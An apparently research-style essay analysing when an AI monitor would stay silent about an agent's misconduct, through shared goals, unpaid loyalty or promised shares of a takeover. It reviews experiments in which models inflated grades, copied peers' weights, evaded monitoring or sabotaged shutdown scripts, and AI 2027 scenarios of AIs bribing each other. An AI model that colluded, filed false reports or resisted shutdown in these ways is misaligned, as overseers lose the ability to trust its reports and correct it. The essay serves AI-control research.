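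In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) studied coordination that breaks a rule. They modelled their experiment on incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI agents used an internal software registry and a public wiki as message boards, against their developers' intentions. In the experiment, copies of a model took the same four-question quiz, each with notes containing only two of the answers. The copies could all write on a shared wiki but could open a page only by typing its exact title, so two copies had to think of the same title to pass on an answer. The instructions forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's.

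Across five models, the copies obtained missing answers this way in 17 percent of the possible cases when there were two copies, and in 56 percent when there were 128. The figure for pairs is more relevant to a single agent and its monitor. It is far below 75 percent, but guessing a page title is harder than guessing whether a monitor will stay silent. Much of the increase occurred because, with more copies, at least one was more likely to have posted the answer under a given title. In the largest groups, copies also responded to what they saw others had done, and some posted more after reading a page with many notes. An agent that could read how earlier reviews turned out might gain confidence in the same way. If monitors had let nine out of ten similar shortcuts pass, the agent would have good reason to put *p* above 0.75 without any focal point.

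Models that are able to coordinate may not be willing to. In groups of 16, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never shared answers when the instructions forbade it. When Tan and colleagues removed the rule, the copies settled on one wiki page title and obtained missing answers in 55 percent of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki even without the rule. Copies of Gemma 3 27B shared answers slightly more with the rule than without it. The experiment doesn't show why a copy that already had an answer would post it, since posting didn't raise its own score on that question.

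An agent whose monitor is a copy of it can also get evidence about what the monitor will do by considering what it would do in the monitor's place. This evidence is informative to the extent that the two copies' decisions are correlated, which depends partly on whether they have the same goals.

### Whether similar training produces the same goals

The argument that a monitor would stay silent about an agent's misbehavior without being paid often rests on the inference that, because the two had the same training, they have the same terminal goals, meaning the things they value for their own sake. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* claims only that models with a shared training history might have similar misaligned goals, and it distinguishes several kinds of sameness that the inference treats as one. For example, two models can come from the same initial training but have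 different weights after later training, and two instances can have identical weights but no text, memory or reward in common.

The inference is strongest when the monitor and the agent have identical weights, provided the goal is impersonal and comes from the weights. But much of what a model pursues in an episode comes from its instructions, and the monitor is instructed to find fault with the agent's work. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's experiment, a role description was enough to keep models from following the payoffs. If a reviewing role influences a monitor as strongly, *a* could be close to zero even when the monitor is an exact copy of the agent.

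Training can also build the difference into the weights. Suppose a developer rewards a model for passing tests when it writes code, and for criticisms that human raters find accurate when it reviews code. The model can easily tell which task it has. The post suggests that it may then be useful to think of the writer and the reviewer as two agents, even though they share the same weights.

Two copies of a model can be alike in every respect and still not share a goal, if each cares only about its own outcomes. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes "fitness-seekers", AI systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation. Redwood sees signs of this motivation in current models that write code to fit the tests or play down problems in their work. It considers a monitor that wants only its own reward especially promising, because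 such a monitor would readily report another model like itself to raise its score.

Some fitness-seekers are less reliable as monitors. One that wants its own patterns of thought to remain in use might hide another instance's misconduct, because exposure could lead the developer to withdraw or retrain the whole model. Under the condition, this monitor has a stake in the agent's success even though they share no larger aim. Goals may also change after release. Redwood Research worries that one instance could adopt an ambitious long-term goal and spread it to others through shared memory or text. A monitor's overlap with the agent could then rise from 0.3 during testing to above 0.5, and a developer who relied on the tests would not know. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative.

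The inference is weaker still for different generations of a model. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers whether a misaligned model could count on its successors to share its goals. A model with self-regarding preferences basically could not. Two misaligned models are also unlikely to share goals if training in effect draws each model's goals at random from the many that would produce good performance. A developer could make shared goals even less likely by changing major elements of training, such as the data, from one model to the next.

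Redwood Research adds that a model unsure of its own values would be even less sure that another model shares them. A commenter on Redwood Research's post disputes this, since a model could be unsure of its values and still believe that misaligned AI systems would all arrive at similar ones after reflection. The commenter is right that uncertainty about one's own values alone isn't evidence of a difference. But the monitor would have to be fairly confident of this convergence before acting on it. If the monitor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the agent's goal is the one it would endorse, and gives the goal no value otherwise, its overlap is in effect 0.4, so it reports the agent in the running example.

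Complete agreement isn't necessary, however. Two models might want different things and still prefer each other's success to the principal's. To allow for this, let *H* be the harm that the agent's success does to the principal, and let *b* be how much the monitor cares about that harm, from 0 to 1. The monitor now stays silent when

*d* × (*a* × *V* − *b* × *H*) > *c*.

In one example, the monitor's overlap with the agent is 0.8, *V* and *H* are both 1,000, *d* is 0.01 and *c* is 5. A monitor that doesn't care about the principal gains 0.01 × 800 = 8 points by staying silent, which is more than *c*, so it stays silent. If *b* is 0.4, the gain falls to 0.01 × (800 − 400) = 4 points, which is less than *c*, so the monitor reports even though it cares twice as much about the agent's success as about the principal's loss. If *H* is 2,000 instead, the two terms cancel and the monitor has no reason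 to stay silent even if *c* is 0.

Developers train their models to care about the people they serve, so this second kind of overlap is at least as plausible as the first. But if common training gives the monitor some concern for the principal, it presumably gives the agent the same concern, and the agent may never cheat. The monitor's concern matters most when something has changed the agent alone, such as a user's instructions or a long and frustrating task.

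A monitor may also object to filing a false report, whatever the consequences. Giebe and Gürtler rely on a slight dislike of lying to explain why an indifferent supervisor tells the truth. In an AI monitor, a trained reluctance to deceive would add to *c*. A reluctance worth 6 points would raise *c* from 5 to 11, and the monitor would then report even an agent whose goals it shared completely.

### Whether unpaid silence is collusion

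Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition. Writers commonly call it explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. The usual definitions concern parties that would otherwise compete, such as rival firms that would each gain by undercutting the other. Such definitions would leave out an agent and a monitor with the same goal, because the two have no rivalry to overcome.

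*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of tacit collusion among sales agents in an online marketplace. Each agent independently works out that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so they all keep prices high without exchanging messages or money.

Self-interested agents can collude without paying each other, so the absence of a payment doesn't show that they share a goal. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) models two such agents that secretly coordinate how much work they do for a principal. If they are equally capable, they split the work evenly, and neither pays the other because the even split already leaves both better off. If one is more capable, it does all the work and pays the other to do nothing.

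If collusion means hidden cooperation at the principal's expense, it includes the case where an agent cheats because it expects a sympathetic monitor, and the monitor knowingly lets the cheating pass. The term fits less well if the agent doesn't know the monitor is on its side. The monitor's silence is then one-sided, much like the leniency in Giebe and Gürtler's model, where supervisors give false praise even though collusion is, by assumption, too costly to attempt. Either way, the principal doesn't get a report of the cheating. But an agent that doesn't expect protection is less likely to cheat, so one-sided silence should do less damage.

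A monitor might also stay silent because it sees nothing wrong. Kwak (2014) describes the human equivalent in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. In 1992, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. The regulators could have had plausible reasons to believe that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper, and Kwak doesn't claim that anyone bribed them.

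Kwak argues that regulators can come to see the world as the industry does. According to ProMarket, he says this can happen because regulators are more receptive to people they regard as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. A monitor that is a copy of the agent starts with the same outlook, without any of these influences. If the agent has concluded that deleting a failing test is reasonable, the monitor may accept the same argument, whatever its goals. It then has no finding to suppress, so the condition for silence doesn't apply, and a larger reward for reporting would help only if it led the monitor to look harder.

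The principal may be able to tell these cases apart by reading the monitor's reasoning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this for the sales agents, whose written reasoning would reveal why they kept prices high when their messages would not. A monitor that stays silent to help the agent might write down that reason, while one that shares the agent's outlook would write only that the work looked fine. Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that such influence is similarly hard to identify in human regulators, because regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation.

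## Experiments in which models protect other models unpaid

Researchers have begun to test whether language models will save another model from shutdown without being offered anything in return. Many do, some by giving a false report. A monitor that acted for the same reasons would need no bribe. But the models could have had several reasons, and not all of them would lead a monitor to protect an agent it has caught cheating.

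### Grading a model that faces shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company, OpenBrain, on an ordinary office task that affected a second agent, the peer. The peer was usually named after the tested model's family, so a Gemini model dealt with "Gemini Agent 2".

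The supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six scenarios. In two of them, the model acts as a monitor. In one, it writes a financial report on the peer and gives it a grade from A to C. The accounts show a loss, which calls for a C, and a C means shutdown. In the other, it marks 20 of the peer's answers and reports the average. Company policy shuts down any agent that scores below a threshold of 80 or 90 percent, and the peer's answers merit a score below it. In both scenarios, the model can prevent the shutdown by inflating the grade or score.

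Two more scenarios extend the marking task. One adds a settings file that can switch off the shutdown policy, to see whether the model edits the file. The other tells the model to carry out the shutdown itself, and tests whether it behaves differently when it believes the company is reviewing its decisions than when it believes nobody is. In the last two scenarios, which involve no marking, the model is clearing a server that holds the peer's weights, and the team checks whether it copies them to safety.

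Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer. The model had only a record of their past interactions, a memory file summarising 47 rounds of games that test trust, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain by exploiting the other's cooperation. A "good" peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a "neutral" one 5.2 and a "bad" one 2.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides had cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds with the good peer and in 2 of 15 with the bad one. The team chose games because they were unrelated to the office task, which made the model less likely to infer that it would need the peer's help.

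All eight models protected the peer in at least some scenarios. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99 percent, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Gratitude might explain why cooperative peers received more protection, but it doesn't explain why uncooperative peers received any.

### How the study counts protection

For the grading scenarios, Potter and colleagues subtract a baseline rate, measured by how often the model inflates the same peer's grade when the policy doesn't mention shutdown. Suppose a model inflates the grade in 30 of 50 runs when a low grade means shutdown, and in 10 of 50 when it doesn't. They would count 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points as protection and exclude the other 20 as ordinary leniency or bad marking.

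The scenarios about settings and weights have no such baseline. The study compares their rates of protective behavior with zero, so a model that routinely backed up large files before deleting them would count as protecting its peer. The grading results are better evidence about monitors because they involve a false report and rule out more of the innocent explanations.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical, and the study counts these refusals separately. A refusal may delay a shutdown, but it isn't collusion, because the principal can see that the monitor hasn't done its job.

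### How much regard a high rate implies

A weak preference could produce a rate of 99 percent, so the rate doesn't establish strong loyalty. In the condition for unpaid silence, the monitor compares *d* × *a* × *V* with the cost of silence, *c*. Only the grade determines whether the peer survives, so *d* is 1. The basic scenarios include no reward for an honest grade and no penalty for a false one, so *c* consists only of any reluctance the monitor has to mislead its employer. If survival is worth 100 points to the peer (*V*) and the monitor's goal overlap (*a*) is just 0.02, inflating the grade is worth 2 points to the monitor. It would inflate the grade every time if *c* was below 2, and never if *c* was 5.

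Comparing reviewed and unreviewed decisions gives some idea of how models respond to a higher *c*. In the reviewed version, the company warns that it will retrain or replace evaluators that break its policy. Potter and colleagues found that some models complied more when they expected a review, as a monitor that weighs consequences would. But the warning also makes it clearer that the company wants its policy followed to the letter, so a model might comply more even if the threat had no effect on it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by repeating the policy just as firmly in both versions and threatening a penalty in only one.

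If the penalty alone made models comply more often, raising *c* should make unpaid silence rarer in real oversight too. The experimenter could then vary the penalty to find out how much a model would give up for its peer.

### A replication, with people in the peer's place

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another group, repeated the main scenarios on five of the eight models. In most of them, protection again increased as the past relationship improved. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its original set-up, perhaps because Google had changed something behind the model's interface. The original study used 50 runs per condition, few enough that two measurements of a true rate of 50 percent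 can differ by almost 20 points by chance, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee. The relationship history stayed the same, but a low score now meant that the employee would lose their job. The four models tested this way protected people about as much as they protected AI agents. This counts heavily against the idea that the models were favoring other AIs. A human employee doesn't have the model's weights or training, so any goals they share must come from somewhere else. A model might still spare a person out of kindness and a copy because of shared goals, with the two rates matching by chance, but a single explanation for both is simpler.

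In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect the peer less, though not at every step across the five sizes tested, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. This is roughly the opposite of what a deliberate plan to protect other AI systems would predict, since such planning would presumably become more common as models became more capable. Some of what looks like loyalty in small models may just be poor instruction-following. The smallest model often didn't read its memory file until the experimenters added a reminder, which raised the share of runs in which it did from about 46 to 99 percent. Larger models may also be better at noticing that they are in an experiment, in which case the trend is weaker evidence of how they behave at work.

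Poor instruction-following can't explain Kimi K2.5's misaligned behaviour. In 99 percent of the runs that showed it, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. If every model had the same hidden goal and needed only time to work out how to pursue it, more reasoning should have the same effect on all of them.

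The replication also followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of its later training. The rates of the four kinds of protective behaviour added up to 16.3 percentage points after the first stage, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the finished model. Within that total, copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour grew from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who tested only for copied weights would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem. The result comes from a single model, far smaller than the models developers use as monitors.

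### The Stuttgart and Oxford study

Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford gave agents the job of overseeing another system and shutting it down if necessary. In 38.3 percent of cases the agents tried to prevent the shutdown, according to AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language news report that relies on the German newspaper Bild. Some tampered with the shutdown script or deleted important files, and some discussed how to avoid setting off alarms. One compared shutting down the other system to murder if it meant losing the data that made up its context, memory or identity.

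The press accounts disagree about whose shutdown the agents resisted. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), an interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, says that 38 percent of agents sabotaged their own shutdown. That would be evidence that the agents had a self-interested goal, but little evidence of whether one model will protect another. AOinform also reports that some agents invoked a right to self-defence, which fits protecting themselves better than protecting another model.

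Sabotage became more common as the number of agents grew. Agents may encourage each other, but a larger group would also be more likely to contain a saboteur even if each agent acted independently. If each agent independently has a one-in-ten chance of interfering, a group of five has a 41 percent chance of containing at least one that does. Measuring the share of agents that interfere, rather than the share of groups in which any agent does, would show whether being in a group changes how an individual agent behaves.

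The agents also resisted more when the shutdown looked more final. Either moral concern for the partner or caution about steps that can't be undone could explain this. The researchers think the agents were reproducing behaviour and arguments from their training data, and they don't take the results as a sign of consciousness.

### Lenient marking without a motive

A model can also mark its own family's work too generously without trying to protect anyone. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied models that scored their own summaries above those of others when human readers thought them equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri offered a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They found that models gave higher marks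 than people did to text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. A model's own writing is predictable to it, so it can get higher marks even if authorship itself doesn't affect the score.

Shared mistakes have a similar effect, because a model doesn't detect a peer's errors when it makes the same ones. Suppose a peer needs 80 percent to stay in service and gets 14 of 20 answers right, or 70 percent. A copy of the peer that makes three of the same six mistakes marks those three answers correct and reports 17 out of 20, or 85 percent, so the peer passes. A marker from another family that misses only one of the errors reports 75 percent, and the peer fails.

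The baseline in the peer-preservation study controls for leniency caused by shared false beliefs, since the monitor would hold those beliefs whether or not a low score meant shutdown for the peer. Most companies that use one model to check another have no such baseline, so they see only that the monitor passes a lot of work from its own model family.

Changing which model the instructions name as the author would help to distinguish loyalty from leniency. A model is responding to the named author if it marks an unrelated model's answers generously when told they came from its own family, but to the text if it is generous to its family's answers even when they are attributed to an unrelated model. Only a response to the named author suggests that the model has a goal, and even that could be a habit of trusting a familiar name.

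### Stories and suspected tests

The peer-preservation scenarios read like fiction. A model learns that a colleague has treated it fairly for four weeks, and then that its next report will get that colleague shut down. Language models are trained on many stories in which the hero refuses to betray a friend, and they may be continuing one here. The company in the scenarios is called OpenBrain, which could add to this impression because the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers, has the same name. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, says in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that "models are just doing weird things" and that researchers should try to understand them better.

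The follow-up paper tests this explanation by removing the cues one at a time. One version replaces OpenBrain with the model's real developer. Another replaces the trust games with a record of chats about the weather, travel, languages and astronomy. A third leaves out a passage that encourages the agent to plan carefully and tells it that it needs no permission. If models are acting out a story about loyalty, they should protect a peer with a trust score of 9.5 much more often than one they have only chatted with. The team also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that people use for real work, with working servers instead of simulated ones, but these tests kept the memory file about the loyal peer, so that story cue was still present.

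If the behaviour is role-play, it would depend on details that a developer can control, such as whether the monitor ever reads about its past dealings with the agent. It would still be harmful, because a monitor playing a loyal colleague files a false report.

Models may also suspect they are being tested, which could push the results either way. A model that thought its developer was checking its obedience would shut the peer down, while one that thought the researchers were hoping for a rescue might provide one. In 16 of the runs with working servers, the agent inspected the peer's weights file and found it was almost entirely zeros. In two of these, it also discovered the script that faked the file's size. The team saw no major change in behaviour as a result. This is mildly reassuring, but 16 runs is a small sample, and an agent may be suspicious without investigating.

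### Reluctance to delete things

A careful administrator might copy a peer's weights before wiping a server, as with any large file that nobody can replace, and the basic version of the deletion task doesn't forbid this. The follow-up adds a notice that the company no longer needs the files, and runs the same task with a customer database instead of the weights. The database is slightly larger and more recent, so it should look at least as valuable. If models rescue the database as often as the weights, they are being cautious about deleting things, but if they rescue the weights far more often, they care about something specific to the peer.

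Another version makes the model choose between a peer's weights and the files of a human colleague, Sarah Chen, who has the same trust score of 9.5. The second server has room for only one. In some runs the models moved other company files to make room for both, which suggests that they were avoiding any loss of data. But that doesn't explain one run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company was legally required to keep.

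Models can also resist a shutdown when there is no peer to protect. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown all affected how often they did so. Trying to finish the task can't explain the inflated grades in the peer-preservation study, because the task was to grade honestly. But the sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust any single rate. In the follow-up, some models are therefore told to grade strictly on the data without inflating, and any protection that persists under that instruction is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding.

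### Moral concern and shared goals

Moral concern fits much of the evidence. It would explain why some Claude models refused to take part, why models protected people as well as AI agents, and why agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study resisted shutdowns more when they were final. It would also explain why models gave uncooperative peers some protection, since most people think even an unpleasant colleague shouldn't be killed. The models' own explanations are weaker evidence, because a model that had picked up the behaviour from stories would have picked up the moral arguments too.

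The evidence that models protect each other because they share goals is weaker. In the peer-preservation study, the peer has lost money or given poor answers, but it has no plan that the model could support. Given its baseline, the study also measures only the protection that the threat of shutdown adds. It doesn't show that a model would hide a peer's misconduct because it wanted the misconduct to succeed.

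A model could still have an interest in the peer's survival if, like one kind of fitness-seeker, it wants its own patterns of thought to remain in use. The follow-up tests this by giving some Gemini and Claude models a peer from their own family, and others a peer from a rival company, an open-weight model or an invented model called Alpha. A model that wants its own family to survive should protect a peer from that family but not Alpha. Equal protection for all four kinds of peer would suggest a more general concern, consistent with the replication's result for human employees.

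A monitor's moral concern for an agent depends on what would happen to the agent, whereas a shared goal depends on what the agent is doing. Suppose a monitor finds that an agent has slipped a back door into some code. A monitor with moral scruples might keep quiet if a report would lead to the agent's permanent deletion, but it would have no reason to stay silent if the developer would only remove the back door and let the agent carry on. A monitor that wanted the back door to work would stay silent in both cases.

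An experiment could test whether a silent monitor is protecting the agent or the agent's plan by independently varying the penalty and the purpose of the misconduct. In half the runs, a report would lead to the agent's deletion, and in the other half only to a correction. The misconduct would either serve a goal the monitor is known to have or serve no purpose the monitor cares about. If the monitor stayed silent more often when the agent faced deletion, whatever the misconduct was for, it would be protecting the agent. If it stayed silent more often when the misconduct served the monitor's goal, even when the agent faced only a correction, it would be protecting the plan.

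## How much a promised share of a post-takeover world is worth to a monitor

An agent might also offer a reward to a monitor that has different goals and doesn't care about the agent, in return for its silence. The agent may have nothing to give now. But if it is working towards a takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control of the world from humans, it could promise the monitor a share of what those systems would control. The monitor would be like an official who goes easy on a defence contractor in the hope of a job years later.

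### Who has proposed such deals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described such a deal in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises it in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An AI that secretly wants to make as many paperclips as possible checks the code of another AI, which secretly wants to make staples. The staple-maker hides a commitment in its code to share the proceeds of a takeover, and the paperclip-maker finds and verifies it. A world full of staples is worth nothing to the paperclip-maker, so without the promise it would have no reason to stay silent.

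Carlsmith describes a version of the deal that needs no contact between the two models. A model plants a back door in some code, expecting a model two generations later to use it to escape, take over and then reward the first model. If such deals worked, a model could gain from a takeover by systems with goals quite different from its own. Carlsmith thinks this possibility deserves serious attention, but doubts that AI systems would unite against humans as readily as Yudkowsky assumes, given "the many forms of incumbent power that humans will bring to the table". He thinks Yudkowsky's argument fits vastly superhuman systems better than systems only somewhat more capable than humans.

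On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, discussed how a rogue AI might use similar promises to recruit human allies, such as countries that have fallen behind in AI. He said that giving its helpers a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly". The same reasoning applies to a monitor, since an agent that expects to control everything can promise a lot and still have plenty left.

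One of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* includes a deal between rival AIs. An American model called Agent-5 gradually takes over the company and government that rely on it. Only DeepCent-2, a Chinese model, understands what is happening, because it would do the same if it could. The two models want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans and later design a joint successor that inherits both sets of goals. Agent-5's official monitors include an older model, Agent-4, but not DeepCent-2. Agent-4 also keeps quiet, but it needs no share because it designed Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

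### When the gamble beats a safe share

Suppose that a report from the monitor would end the plot, and that the winner of a takeover would keep its promises. Let *h* be the share of the world's resources that humans would leave to the monitor's goals if it reported. For the paperclip-maker, *h* is whatever part of the world would go into paperclips under human control. Let *x* be the share the agent promises, and *p* the chance that the takeover succeeds if the monitor stays silent. If the takeover fails, the monitor gets nothing. A monitor that values resources in proportion to their amount stays silent when

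*p* × *x* > *h*.

With *p* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.1, silence is worth 0.02, so the monitor stays silent if *h* is 0.01 and reports if *h* is 0.05. To keep the monitor silent when *h* is 0.05, the agent would have to promise it more than a quarter of the world. If *h* were 0.2 or more, no promise would be enough.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes the same comparison for an AI system that could seize the whole universe. If the system values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent one. Offers from humans, which Lukas Finnveden recommends in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, are one thing that raises *h*.

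This arithmetic applies whether or not the monitor has feelings. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AI systems can make deals with humans as long as "they act like they're able to make deals". The same condition is enough for a deal between two AI systems.

The monitor does need an estimate of *p*, and general views about AI risk are a poor guide to it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But the monitor has to judge whether this particular agent's plan will work, and a plan it has already noticed may not be very good.

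Delay also reduces the value of the promise. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape or take over for at least a year, so it has no reason to work towards a takeover. A more patient monitor might halve the value it places on a share for each year it has to wait. If the takeover were five years away, the 0.02 would shrink to about 0.0006.

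### Monitors that want little

Many goals don't call for ever more resources. Suppose a monitor values 1 percent of the world at 0.9 and 10 percent at 1, which satisfies it completely. With *h* = 0.01, reporting is worth 0.9. If the agent offers 10 percent with the same one-in-five chance of success, silence is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the monitor reports. A monitor that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept the same offer.

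The agent can't win over an easily satisfied monitor just by promising it a larger share, because even the whole world is worth only 1 to that monitor. The agent would have to convince it that the takeover was more than 90 percent likely to succeed.

In Carlsmith's example, a model that wants to make at least one paperclip, and could make a dozen now, would gain little from a small chance of controlling the galaxy. A model that values every paperclip equally might compare the dozen with the 10<sup>70</sup> it could make after a takeover. What humans would leave it is practically zero by comparison, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a 10 percent share would be worth more. Carlsmith adds that a model that also has other goals need not give paperclips overwhelming priority.

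The easily satisfied monitor is hard for the agent to win over only if humans would leave it something. If *h* is zero, it would stay silent for a promise of just 1 percent, because 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 is better than nothing. Either side can therefore win it over with a small share, and humans have the advantage of being able to offer 1 percent without a gamble. Some monitors may already have most of what they want. For example, one that likes solving mathematical problems might get plenty of them in its ordinary work.

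The monitor's refusal also depends on losing its share if the takeover fails. If nobody discovered its silence, it would keep its 1 percent after a failure. Silence would then be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 from reporting. But a 3 percent chance that investigators would discover its silence after a failed takeover and take away its share is enough to make reporting the better choice. The chance is probably higher, since investigators would presumably look hard at any monitor that had passed the agent's work. The monitor that values resources in proportion would accept the gamble at *h* = 0.01 even if discovery were certain.

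### What share the two sides could agree on

If a monitor values resources in proportion to their amount, the lowest share it can accept is *h* divided by *p*, where *h* is the share humans would leave it if it behaved and *p* is the chance that the takeover succeeds. The agent has a minimum too, because it also gives up whatever humans would have left it. Suppose humans would leave each of them 5 percent and the takeover has a one-in-five chance of success. Each then needs at least 25 percent of the winnings, so they can agree on any share for the monitor between 25 and 75 percent. If humans would leave each of them only 1 percent, the range widens to between 5 and 95 percent. At 10 percent each, both need half, and neither can gain from a deal. No deal can benefit both such parties once the shares humans would leave them add up to *p* or more.

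Within the range, the outcome depends on who is in the stronger position. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, two AI systems negotiate explicitly. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, an American model that serves its owners, and admits that it doesn't care about China. Safer-4's side is more powerful, so it gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for "an extra few percent of resources". This extra share is small because DeepCent-2 loses nothing it values. A monitor that cared as little about its principal would likewise need compensation only for its own lost share.

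AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario, comes closer to showing a monitor being bribed. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the company that receives the copy tells its own model, Deep-1, to study it cautiously. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, gets around the company's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 in secret and joins forces with it. By December 2027, the pair put their chance of a takeover at only 10 percent. They settle with Elara-3, a model loyal to the United States, and divide space three ways. Deep-2, the upgraded Deep-1, gets 50 percent, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25 percent each.

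Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership. If the two would have divided the world in the same proportions after a takeover, Deep-2's gamble was worth 0.1 × 0.67, or about 7 percent of everything. A credible human offer of 8 percent would have outbid Agent-4, provided that Deep-2 valued resources in proportion to their amount.

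The weaker pair end up with three-quarters of space because Elara-3 dislikes both destruction and risk. It would rather take a guaranteed quarter than fight for a likely victory and risk losing everything. Caution can therefore make a monitor easy to threaten, even though it also makes the monitor hard to tempt with a gamble.

These scenarios show only what terms people who study AI takeovers find plausible. The follow-up's author thinks it just as plausible that the deal would collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

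### Sharing the winnings among many

Each monitor that the agent has to win over needs its own share. With *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, the agent and each monitor need at least 5 percent, so nineteen monitors would use up everything the agent could give away. If humans would leave each AI 5 percent instead of 1 percent, three monitors would do so. A principal could therefore defeat this kind of bribe by adding monitors, even if every monitor would accept a large enough share.

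Adding monitors increases the total share an agent must promise only if the monitors want separate shares. If ten copies of a model have the same impersonal goal, such as filling the world with paperclips, a single promise of 5 percent satisfies all ten. Copies with self-regarding goals would each need their own share. The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* are closer to the first kind, because individual copies don't mind being shut down while the group as a whole tries to survive and expand. An agent could recruit thousands of such monitors with the same share it would promise to one.

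Other AI systems may claim part of the winnings without monitoring anything. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising and could join it. By then, so many systems with different values might be competing for power that the model would get very little or nothing. If a hundred systems divided the world equally, each share would be 1 percent. With a one-in-five chance of success, the promise of that share is worth 0.002, less than an *h* of 0.01.

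### Monitors the agent could do without

Often a report wouldn't end the plot. Suppose it would only lower the chance of a successful takeover from 20 to 19 percent. Silence is then worth one percentage point to the agent, which will give up at most 5 percent of its winnings for it. If the monitor reports, it keeps its *h* of 0.01 unless the takeover succeeds anyway, so reporting is worth 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The monitor would receive a promised share only if the takeover succeeded, so it needs a share of at least 0.0081 / 0.20, or about 4 percent. The two can still agree on a share between 4 and 5 percent, but the agent will refuse a monitor that demands 10 percent. If *h* is 0.05, the monitor needs about 20 percent, and no deal is possible.

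Competition also reduces the share a monitor can demand if the agent can choose which of several monitors will review its work. Any monitor that asks for more than the minimum will lose the deal to another. Shulman imagines a rogue AI system using this argument on hesitant governments: "If you don't do it others may accept the deal."

When the agent needs every monitor to stay silent, the last monitor to settle can demand a much larger share. Suppose there are three monitors, each of which would accept 5 percent, and the agent needs 5 percent for itself. Once two monitors have accepted 5 percent, the third can demand up to 85 percent, because the others get nothing unless it stays silent. Each monitor therefore wants to settle last, and the bargaining may break down, as it can when a developer has to buy every house on a street.

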